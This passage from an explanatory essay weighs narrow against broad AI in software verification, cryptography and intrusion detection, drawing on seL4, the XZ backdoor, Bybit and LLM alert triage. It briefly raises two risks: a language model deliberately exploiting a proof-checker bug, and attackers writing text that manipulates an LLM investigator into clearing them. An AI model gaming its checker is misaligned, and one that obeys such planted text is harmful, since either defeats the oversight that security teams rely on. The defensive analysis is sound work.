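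These steps cover every card number and every list. Testing couldn't cover them all, since even a list of eight 32-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible contents. The proof also holds if a thief scrambles the list. The program might then fail to recognise a valid card, but it would still never read outside the array.

In his book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley published a program that used the same calculation, with an argument for its correctness. Joshua Bloch used the program in Java's standard library, and in 2006 he reported that the Java version had contained a bug for about nine years. The proof treats low and high as whole numbers of any size, but Java stored them in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647. In a list of 1.5 billion numbers, a search of the upper half starts by adding 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The sum is too large, so it wraps round to a negative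 number, and the program halves it and tries to read slot −1,022,483,648. Java then stops the program, but a program in a language with fewer checks might read some other part of memory.

The fix is to calculate mid as low + (high − low) / 2, which never produces a number that large. The three steps were logically sound, but step 2 assumed that integers could be any size, and the computer's integers have a maximum.

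### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4's code does what an abstract description of the kernel requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about two lines of code per person per working day. Later proofs showed that a program without the right permissions can't read or change another program's data.

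DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid professional hackers to attack an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4. DARPA gave them control of the part of the computer that ran the camera, and they could not reach the flight controls from there. This is only one team's failure, but the proofs predict this kind of failure without anyone having to guess which tricks the hackers would use.

The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its makers describe, and they don't cover what an attacker can learn from timing. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out a secret key by measuring how long a computer takes to use it. Processors save time by running some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, published in 2018, used this to read memory that should have been off limits. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification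 is Not Verifiable*, points out that seL4 and a verified compiler called CompCert both had bugs, even though they went through extensive peer review and other researchers built on them.

So part of the argument against domain confinement still holds. An attacker can use a fact from any field, such as processor design, to break an assumption of the proof. The proof still helps the defender, because most attacks fail and she can write down and check many of its assumptions, though she can't check those she doesn't know she has made.

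### Proofs for 123 libraries

Language models have made proofs like these much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a program-verification company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's researchers argue that such proofs are now necessary because AI can easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software.

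The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Anthropic turned these tests into specifications. For 239 entry points, the places where a test starts running a library's code, Claude proved that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that this rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and Keles puts its output at a billion lines of proof code.

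Claude also found bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, repaired them, and proved the repaired versions safe. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers probably missed it because they mostly try small inputs, which run faster.

| | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
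|---|---|---|
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors, failed internal checks | Wrong answers |
| Ways into a library | The 239 entry points | Any other use of the same library |
| Inputs | Under 64 MB | Anything larger |
| Programs | One thread, which does one thing at a time | Several threads running at once |
| Computer | A model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux | Other processors, and any way in which the real system differs from the model |

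The first row matters most to an owner. A password checker that accepts every password could pass, because it never crashes. The last row is also a serious limit. Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so the proofs don't strictly apply to the copies of these libraries they run.

Keles approves of the decision to prove things about compiled code, because then nobody has to trust the compiler, which may have bugs, or model every programming language separately. But the models of the processor and of Linux are still large, and people have to check them by other means. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead state which properties of which program have been proved. He worries that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold, while the number of experts who used to examine such claims has not grown.

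### A large prover and a small checker

Claude wrote the proofs, and a much smaller program, the kernel of the proof-writing system Rocq, checked every logical step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

The proof checker is about as narrow as a program can be. It has no model of people or the world, yet it lets developers use a broad AI to write proofs without trusting the AI.

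Checkers can have bugs too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written the kernel of Lean, which checked the Riemann proof, in several languages, so that a mistake in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. The precaution is sensible because in summer 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model has exploited such a bug. An AI that did this on purpose would be an adaptive adversary of the checker, but the program it attacked would be small and closely studied.

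A wrong specification is a more likely source of trouble, because even a perfect checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate one of the company's software kits into formal logic. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that a run like this can't yet establish that the code is correct, because the proofs concern only the model and specification that the AI wrote. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions.

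The same gap appears in FlashProve, a prototype that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Checking the proof for a reply of about a thousand tokens (roughly, pieces of words) takes about 17 seconds. Producing it has an overhead of about 72 times per GPU compared with running the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team used Lean to prove that one of its two verifiers accepts only valid statements. But the team won't promise that its paper, its Lean version and the code it runs all describe the same protocol, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

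### Why a verifier has to be able to refuse

No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is dangerous. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever open a bank's vault. Suppose one could, and call it Judge. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in a sealed simulation and then opens the vault. The new program opens the vault if and only if P finishes, so Judge could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

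Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first academic experiments with computer viruses, used similar reasoning in 1984 to show that no detector can always decide correctly whether a program is a virus. Somebody can write a program that runs the detector on its own code. If the answer is "virus", the program does nothing, and if the answer is "harmless", it spreads, so the detector is wrong either way. The burglar uses the same trick when he runs the police's forecasting program and then goes to a street where they don't expect him.

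These results don't favour broad AI over narrow AI. An AI that understands every field is still a program, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. The theorem also doesn't rule out a detector that is right about nearly all the programs people actually write.

A verifier avoids the problem by accepting only programs that come with a valid proof of harmlessness, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Suppose Cohen's program runs the verifier on itself and spreads only if the verifier accepts it. No valid proof that the program is harmless can exist, because the verifier would accept that proof and the program would spread. So the verifier refuses the program, and the program does nothing. The verifier has refused a harmless program, but a cautious owner can tolerate that mistake.

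In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University built a system in which the owner of a computer publishes a safety rule, and anyone who wants to run code on it must supply a proof that the code obeys the rule. The supplier does the hard work of producing the proof. The owner needs only a program to check it, so it makes no difference whether the supplier is a friend, a criminal or an AI.

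Linux does something similar when a program tries to run small pieces of code in the operating system's core. Its eBPF verifier checks the ways the code could run and rejects it unless it can establish that all of them are safe. Programmers often complain that it rejects code they know to be harmless. The verifier is also much larger than the kernel of a proof system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found a new bug in it, as well as one in the compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

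Refusing anything unproven works as a defense only where the defender can require a proof. A bank can refuse to run unproven software, but it can't require a customer on the telephone to prove that he isn't lying.

### Every attacker with limited computing power

Cryptographers usually can't prove that an attack is impossible, because anyone might guess the secret key, but they can make a guess very unlikely to succeed. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and an attacker who tested a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Cryptographers therefore assume a limit on the attacker's computing power and try to prove that anyone who breaks the system within that limit could also solve a mathematical problem that seems far too hard to solve with that much power.

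A scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 gives a short example. Its public key is a number N, the product of two large secret primes. It is easy to square a number and find the remainder after dividing by N. To forge a signature, an attacker has to reverse this and find a number whose square leaves a given remainder. Suppose he has a machine that can do it. Anybody could then use his machine to find the secret primes:

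1. Pick a number x at random, and give the machine the remainder of x².
2. The machine returns a number y whose square leaves the same remainder.
3. Find the largest number that divides both x − y and N.

For example, take N = 77 and x = 9. The square of 9 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. The machine might return y = 2, whose square is also 4. Then x − y = 7, which is one of the two primes. The numbers 2, 9, 68 and 75 all have squares that leave a remainder of 4, and the machine has no information about which one the user picked. Its answer therefore reveals the primes half the time. If it returns 9 or 68, the user learns nothing and tries again with another number. The chance of failing twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

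The proof doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it holds whether the machine is a computer, a roomful of mathematicians or a superintelligence. If nobody can find the prime factors of N, nobody can forge signatures this way, including attackers who use methods no one has thought of yet.

Cryptography can therefore replace an opponent who adapts (Wiener's Manichaean devil) with a fixed mathematical problem (his Augustinian devil). Factoring N doesn't become easier when a thief learns that the bank relies on it, so banks can use published methods. Cryptography is the best example of a narrow tool to which the argument against domain confinement doesn't apply, because it works against clever, adaptive people without modelling them.

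However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Cryptographers believe it because many capable people have tried to find a fast method and failed.

### When the mathematics weakens

In 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two results in July: an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) observes that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to confirm, because it is a subtle improvement in speed and even a formal proof would depend on the wording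 of the theorem.

More serious findings followed in December, when OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had discovered flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws are in the mathematics, not the software, so they have been there from the start. The companies did not name the affected methods or explain how they found the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how much protection remains. The companies consider the flaws no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat".

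The newer standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses, but they rest on unproved assumptions of their own. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of these standards. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, experts think the attack falls far short of breaking either standard as used today.

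Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how quickly they can replace an algorithm, and should not rely on any single one. The NSA has told operators of sensitive US systems to list everything that depends on cryptography and to leave enough memory and processing power for future replacements. Some of this work is urgent because the chips that check a machine's basic software may be impossible to update after purchase. Replacing an algorithm also does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, since he can keep them until he is able to read them.

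An AI confined to mathematics might be able to find such weaknesses, since they depend only on facts about numbers. But it could not have handled the decisions that followed about whom to tell and how much to publish. People at OpenAI and Anthropic made those decisions in close consultation with the US government, knowing that other laboratories might make the same discoveries and that criminals would read the announcement.

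### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, without breaking any cryptography. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a digital wallet that required several people to sign each transaction with their secret keys. Investigators hired by Bybit found that the thieves had gained access to the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet, and through it had tampered with Safe's website. The altered page showed Bybit's staff a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

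The signatures were genuine. A proof that the wallet never acts without enough valid signatures would have been correct before, during and after the theft. Bybit cared about what its staff meant to approve, and a signature is only indirect evidence of that. Keles compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seat, because engineers can state precisely what an engine should do but have no formula for a good seat. Bybit lost its money through the user interface. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, similarly says that designers of verified software can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people start to use it.

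The Bybit case supports the premise that an attacker's means can come from any field, but Bybit may not have needed an AI that understands deception. A separate device could have translated each transaction into plain words before anyone signed it. The wallet could also have delayed any change of control for two days, which would have held up the thieves however they got the signatures. An anomaly detector might have helped too, since Bybit's staff rarely had a reason to replace the program that controlled the wallet.

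Each of these measures depends on a person realising in advance that a change of control is dangerous. The two-day delay would also have been useless unless somebody with the authority to stop the transaction examined it in that time.

### Finding and repairing flaws

Most software has no proof, so its owners have to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether machines could do this alone. For the final, which ended in August 2025, the organisers inserted flaws into real open-source programs and gave these programs to the systems of seven teams. The teams built their systems with the help of language models such as Claude, according to The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better*.

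DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and each task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won the first prize of $4 million.

The systems needed information about what the code does and what it should never do, but not about who might attack it or why. A patch for a memory error works equally well against an amateur and a foreign army. But unlike a proof, a search for flaws can't establish that none remain.

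Even an incomplete search for flaws can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of finding one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. He has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the defender first repairs 95 of them, the attacker's chance falls to 23%. This assumes that he is no better at finding the remaining flaws than he was at finding the others. He may be worse, because the defender has already removed the easy ones, or better, if he has a newer AI.

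Help Net Security's account of Anthropic's tests suggests that newer AI models find far more software bugs than older ones. The researchers gave nine models the source code of four programs with 21 known bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains part of the improvement, since the newer models' training data covered many of the older bugs. But of the nine bugs that no model had memorized, the three models still found zero, one and five. So a defender who checked her software with last year's model may have missed flaws that an attacker can find with this year's.

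She also depends on other people to act on what the AI finds. Anthropic (2026) describes a programme in which outside security firms sort through Claude's findings and privately notify the software's maintainers, who need time to write a fix. Every user then has to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

The same tests measured how much an AI benefits from knowing what a program is supposed to do. The bugs were logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule that its designers may never have written down. When Claude Mythos 5 had to infer the rules from the code, it found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by trying to write an informal proof that the code was correct. When the researchers told it which rule to check, it found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting a proof. A model confined to code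 might do nearly as well if given the rule, but someone who knows what the program is for would have to supply it.

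## Intrusion detection by comparison with normal activity

Proving software correct and patching its flaws do little against a thief who logs in with a stolen password, because the software is then working as designed. An organisation can still look for traces of the thief in its records of what people and computers do. An anomaly detector can do this by flagging unusual activity, without any information about thieves. But most of what it flags is harmless, and someone with broader knowledge has to work out which alerts matter.

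### How a detector raises an alert

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) describes two main ways to detect intrusions. Signature detection compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. Anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a particular person or computer as suspicious, without reference to known attacks.

The slides for Sommer and Paxson (2010), *Outside the Closed World*, picture a simple anomaly detector as a graph, with the duration of each session on one axis and the volume of data on the other. A detector like this for a payroll clerk's computer could work as follows:

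1. People decide what to measure, in this case the length of each connection and the amount of data it moves.
2. The detector records a month of activity. The clerk's connections last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 4 minutes. They move 20 MB on average, with a standard deviation of 5 MB.
3. For each new connection, the detector calculates how many standard deviations each measurement is from its average. If these numbers are a and b, the score is √(a² + b²).
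4. If the score is above a threshold, such as 4, the detector raises an alert.

A connection that lasts 14 minutes and moves 25 MB scores 1.4, too low to trigger an alert. One that lasts 12 minutes and moves 60 MB scores 8.0 and triggers an alert. It would get the same score whether a clerk was sending holiday photographs to her sister or somebody was stealing payroll data.

Real detectors use many more measurements and more complicated models of normal activity, but they have the same advantage over signatures. They can detect an attack nobody has seen before. Axelsson discusses a large test done for DARPA in which the detection rates of signature detectors fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. An anomaly detector may also catch an employee misusing access she is allowed to have, which is hard to describe in a rule.

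The second step is a weak point because it assumes that no thief was active during the month. If one was, the detector has learned to treat his activity as normal. Axelsson also warns that an attacker may be able to gradually train a detector to accept his behavior as normal.

A lower threshold catches more intruders but also flags more innocent people. Axelsson compares the extreme case to calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

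### Twenty hostile events in a million

Intrusions are so rare that even a very accurate detector is usually wrong when it raises an alert. Axelsson imagines a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are hostile.

Suppose a detector flags 99% of hostile records and only 0.1% of harmless ones. It then raises about 20 true alerts a day (0.99 × 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,980). The share of alerts that are real is

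19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 2%.

People who hear "99% detection" tend to greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm signals a real intrusion, because they forget how rare intrusions are. This mistake is the base-rate fallacy in Axelsson's title. The table shows what happens when the detector changes.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real, with 99% detection | The same, with 50% detection |
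|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 50% to 99% at most doubles the share of alerts that are real, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth can raise that share almost tenfold. Axelsson concluded in 2000 that a useful detector needs a false-alarm rate below about one in 100,000. All the anomaly detectors he could find results for had rates at least ten times higher than that, although some signature detectors came close. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

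At ten minutes each, the 1,020 alerts in the first example would take 170 hours a day to investigate, which would require more than 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Axelsson's site has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Studies of power stations and paper mills led Axelsson to think that most operators lose faith in an alarm long before 98% of its warnings are false. An officer who has lost faith in the alarm may ignore the real alerts too.

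The same arithmetic applies to broad and narrow AI. A superintelligence that flagged 0.1% of harmless records would also raise 1,000 false alerts. Broad knowledge could help only by lowering that rate, for instance if the AI knew that the clerk had just come back from holiday.

The narrow detector also greatly reduces the number of records left to search. About one in 50 of the records it flags is hostile, compared with one in 50,000 of all records. It can miss some hostile records and still catch an intrusion, because an intrusion that leaves ten of them gives it ten chances.

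### Why spam was easier

By 2010, machine learning was successfully recommending books and filtering spam, yet security teams still relied almost entirely on signatures to detect intrusions. Sommer and Paxson argued that this was because machine learning is much better at finding things similar to examples it has seen than things unlike any of them. A bookshop looks for customers with similar tastes, and a spam filter has many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect.

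Treating activity as suspicious because it differs from recorded examples is reasonable only in a closed world, where the examples cover every kind of normal activity. Network traffic varies enormously even when nobody is attacking. A new employee, a software update or the end of the tax year can produce activity that the detector has never recorded.

Mistakes are also more serious in intrusion detection than in recommendation systems or spam filtering. A customer ignores a bad recommendation, and one spam message in the inbox does little harm. But a missed intrusion can ruin a company, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

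Base rates also explain part of the difference. If one email in six is spam and a filter catches 99% of spam and blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, about 99.5% of the messages it blocks are spam. If a detector with the same two rates ran at Axelsson's site, about 2% of its alerts would be real intrusions.

Sommer and Paxson called the difference between "unusual" and "hostile" activity a semantic gap. The analyst needs to know what happened and whether it matters, and she can't learn either from a score of 8.0. Whether it matters depends partly on the organisation's rules, since one office may allow staff to send holiday photographs from work and another may sack them for it. Sommer and Paxson advised making detectors narrower still, by choosing a specific kind of attack and understanding why the chosen measurements would reveal it. A narrower detector has less normal activity to mistake for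 an attack, but someone has to decide in advance which attacks to look for.

Much of this still seems to hold. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) notes that some security teams use AI to detect and classify anomalies, but studies have found low adoption among practitioners, who blamed unreliable alarms and the difficulty of testing the models well enough for high-security work. Those studies did not cover language models. Researchers are still investigating whether detectors can handle unfamiliar traffic and deliberate evasion, and *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares language models with older methods on both.

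A general model isn't necessarily a good detector either. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 tool that used a language model to read computer logs. Experts rated its explanations above 4 out of 5, but when it had to pick out anomalies as they arrived, its F1 score was at most 0.45. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a tool finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms. Today's models are much stronger, so this result is weak evidence of what they could do.

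### A game between spammer and filter

Spam filters also face adversaries. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that most learning programs assume their data doesn't depend on what the program does. Some allow the data to change gradually, but not in response to the program. Spammers study what a filter blocks and send something else, so the filter gets worse once people start using it. At the time, engineers could only fix this by repeatedly rebuilding the filter by hand.

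Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game in which both sides have costs. Their filter gives each feature of a message, such as a particular word, a number based on how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the numbers and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer can alter the message, but each change has a cost, and too many would leave a message that no longer sells his product. He looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than he gains.

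For example, suppose a message is 3 points above the threshold, and each change costs the spammer 1 unit and removes half a point. If a delivered message is worth 20 units to him, he makes the six changes he needs. If the message were 12 points above, he would give up, because the 24 changes he needed would cost more than the message was worth.

The filter can then account for the spammer's reasoning. When a message arrives, it works out which spam messages he would have changed into this one and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. This requires a human model, but only a tiny one containing the spammer's costs and what he gains from success.

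Dalvi and colleagues tested a filter that anticipates how a spammer will disguise his messages, using 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. When the spammer disguised nothing, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. They then tested three versions in which the spammer could make different changes, with different penalties for making them. In the version that was hardest for the ordinary filter, it missed all 481 spam messages, while the new filter missed 93. In the version that was hardest for the new filter, it missed 164, while the ordinary filter missed 408. The new filter also blocked hardly any legitimate mail, partly because a spammer who disguises his messages no longer sends the undisguised kind that legitimate mail sometimes resembles.

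When the game continued for many rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The filter learned to flag whatever disguise the spammer was using, so the spammer dropped it. The filter then stopped flagging that disguise, and the spammer went back to it. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

The results depend on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called such perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. A real spammer may therefore do worse than the one in the experiment, but he may also do something the game leaves out, such as telephoning his victims.

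The experiment is a closed game with a fixed list of changes the adversary can make and a fixed penalty for each. A narrow program can adjust to an adapting adversary in this game without human help. Dalvi and colleagues did not expect this to be enough in practice. They wrote that complete automation will never be possible because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable, and suggested that people might add new features for the filter to measure in each round.

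Spam filters can keep up with new spam partly because spammers send so much of it. Recipients can report each message that gets through, which gives the next version of the filter a new example to learn from. A bank that suffers one serious intrusion in five years has almost no examples to learn from.

### How an engineer found the XZ backdoor

In 2024 an attacker almost gained secret access to many of the world's servers by winning the trust of one volunteer, who had maintained XZ Utils alone since 2009. XZ Utils is free software for compressing data. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, used it.

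*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the project's records. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending in small improvements. Other accounts, which the attackers probably also controlled, added pressure on the mailing list. By the end of 2022 Tan had permission to change the project's code, and in 2023 did most of the routine maintenance. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On affected servers, anyone with the secret key could have run commands without logging in.

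Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found it about a month later while measuring the speed of some database code, not looking for an intruder. He wanted the computer to be otherwise idle, but the program that handles remote logins was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though it was only turning away strangers with wrong usernames. He gave this account in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, to correct the popular story that he had noticed logins becoming slow. His public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), shows that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new version of XZ and 0.299 seconds without it.

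Freund described what he did next in an interview on the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024). He used a profiler, a program that measures where a computer spends its time, to trace the delay to XZ's compression code, which a login should not need. He then remembered that a tool for finding memory errors had produced strange warnings about a month earlier, after some software updates. When he built XZ from its public source code, the problem disappeared, because part of the backdoor was only in the packaged releases.

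He first thought that something had gone wrong at Debian. He had begun writing a report for Debian alone when he realised that the malicious code came from the XZ project itself. He was also suspicious of some test files that the project had added shortly before the release, even though no test used them.

Freund thought Tan was probably responsible, although somebody might have broken into Tan's computer. The backdoor had been causing errors, and over several weeks Tan had written to various mailing lists about "fixes" for them. An innocent person whose computer had been hacked would probably not have done that.

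Narrow programs supplied the processor reading, the login times, the location of the delay and the memory errors, and they needed no information about backdoors to do so. An anomaly detector trained on login times could probably have raised the first alert too, because 0.8 seconds is nearly three times the usual time. But it would only have reported that logins were slow after an update, which nearly always means an ordinary bug. If it had relearned what was normal after the update, it would have stopped reporting the slow logins.

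The rest of the investigation depended on Freund's knowledge and judgment. He knew what a login should involve, connected what he saw with an error from a month before, and changed his mind twice about where the fault lay. Finally, he had to judge a person's honesty from emails. Nobody could have listed these steps in advance. He told the podcast that he had stopped and restarted the investigation a couple of times.

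Researchers have since looked for signs of such people in the records of software projects. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that nobody had previously tried to automate the detection of behaviour like Tan's in other projects. Such behaviour is hard for anomaly detection to catch because Tan spent two years doing what good contributors do. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects, and the early ones appeared legitimate. A comparison with other volunteers might have shown mainly that Tan was unusually helpful.

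Like the Bybit theft, the XZ attack supports the premise that attackers can draw on any field, since it combined expert programming with years of manipulation. It is weaker evidence that a broad investigator will reliably find such attacks. Freund wrote that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". Undiscovered backdoors go unreported, so one success can't show how often this kind of inquiry works.

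### Language models that investigate alerts

Analysts in the security operations centres of large organisations do this kind of inquiry on a smaller scale every day. They review alerts, close the harmless ones and pass on the rest. Many now use general language models, though mostly for the less important parts of the job.

The 2026 survey of alert screening summarises a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. The largest group of queries, 31%, were about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. In 41% of cases the analyst had a single conversation and didn't return to it, though some analysts became regular users.

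Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news. A majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents, because the models lacked technical depth and knowledge of the particular organisation. They blamed this more on their own centres' lack of readiness to use the models properly than on the models themselves. They were still keen to adopt the models, and felt they had little choice because of competition. Some of these opinions may be out of date, since models improved a great deal during the 16 months of interviews.

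Security teams usually complain about false alarms, but these practitioners worried more that people who relied too much on a language model would miss real attacks. Base rates help to explain why. Suppose a model goes through the 1,020 daily alerts from Axelsson's site, correctly dismisses 95% of the false ones and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones. About 69 alerts remain, and about 27% of them are real, which is much better for the people who have to read them. But the model also dismisses one real alert a day and gives a plausible explanation for doing so. If it makes the same mistake about all ten records from one intrusion, nobody will investigate that intrusion.

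Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI agent for the security centre of a large university. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months. They found that analysts spent most of their time copying information from one system to another and little of it judging alerts.

The agent, which runs on a general language model, does the copying. It typically checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the computer that contacted it, and identifies that device and its owner. Each search depends on the result of the one before. The agent then writes a report in the format an analyst would use, and an analyst decides what to do.

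During the last four months, a small group of experienced analysts had the option of using the agent. They reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it cut the heaviest users' time per case by 30–50%. They think analysts accepted it mainly because its evidence was easy to check, and that accuracy alone would not have been enough. These figures come from one university and from the people who built the agent. The estimate of time saved also relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work took without the agent, and reusing its output doesn't prove that its conclusion was right.

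The agent has broad knowledge, but it can call only a fixed set of functions that read information without changing anything. An investigation that goes wrong therefore wastes time but does no other damage. Because only the agent's actions are confined, its success is no evidence that an AI with narrow knowledge could do the same job.

These teams all left the detector narrow, with no understanding of people, and passed its alerts to a broader investigator, at first a human and now a human with a language model. Like ARMOR at Los Angeles airport, the detector can stay narrow only as part of a larger system. It can sort a million records because it needs so little information about each one, but without the investigator it produces a thousand false alerts a day and no explanations.

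A broad investigator also gives an attacker something new to manipulate. Thurner and colleagues had left attacks on the models out of their list of risks, but the practitioners repeatedly brought up such attacks. An attacker may be able to write text that leads a language model reading it to judge him innocent, which wouldn't work against a threshold of 4.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders of narrow detectors can reply that a detector is useful even if it doesn't stop every attack by itself, as long as avoiding it takes more effort or money than the attacker is willing to spend. In the spam game, the spammer gives up on a message once the necessary changes cost more than the message is worth.

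A fraudster who spends $50 on each attempt and earns $1,000 when one succeeds can still profit when a detector stops 90% of his attempts. He takes in an average of $100 per attempt and keeps $50. But if he has to spend another $60 disguising each attempt to maintain that 10% success rate, he loses an average of $10 per attempt and has no reason to continue.

Several imperfect detectors can also be effective together. If an intrusion takes ten steps, and each has a 10% chance of making somebody investigate, the intruder has only about a 35% chance of finishing unnoticed. This assumes the chances of detection are independent, but an intruder who knows how to avoid one alert may know how to avoid them all. It also assumes people still take the alerts seriously after thousands of false ones.

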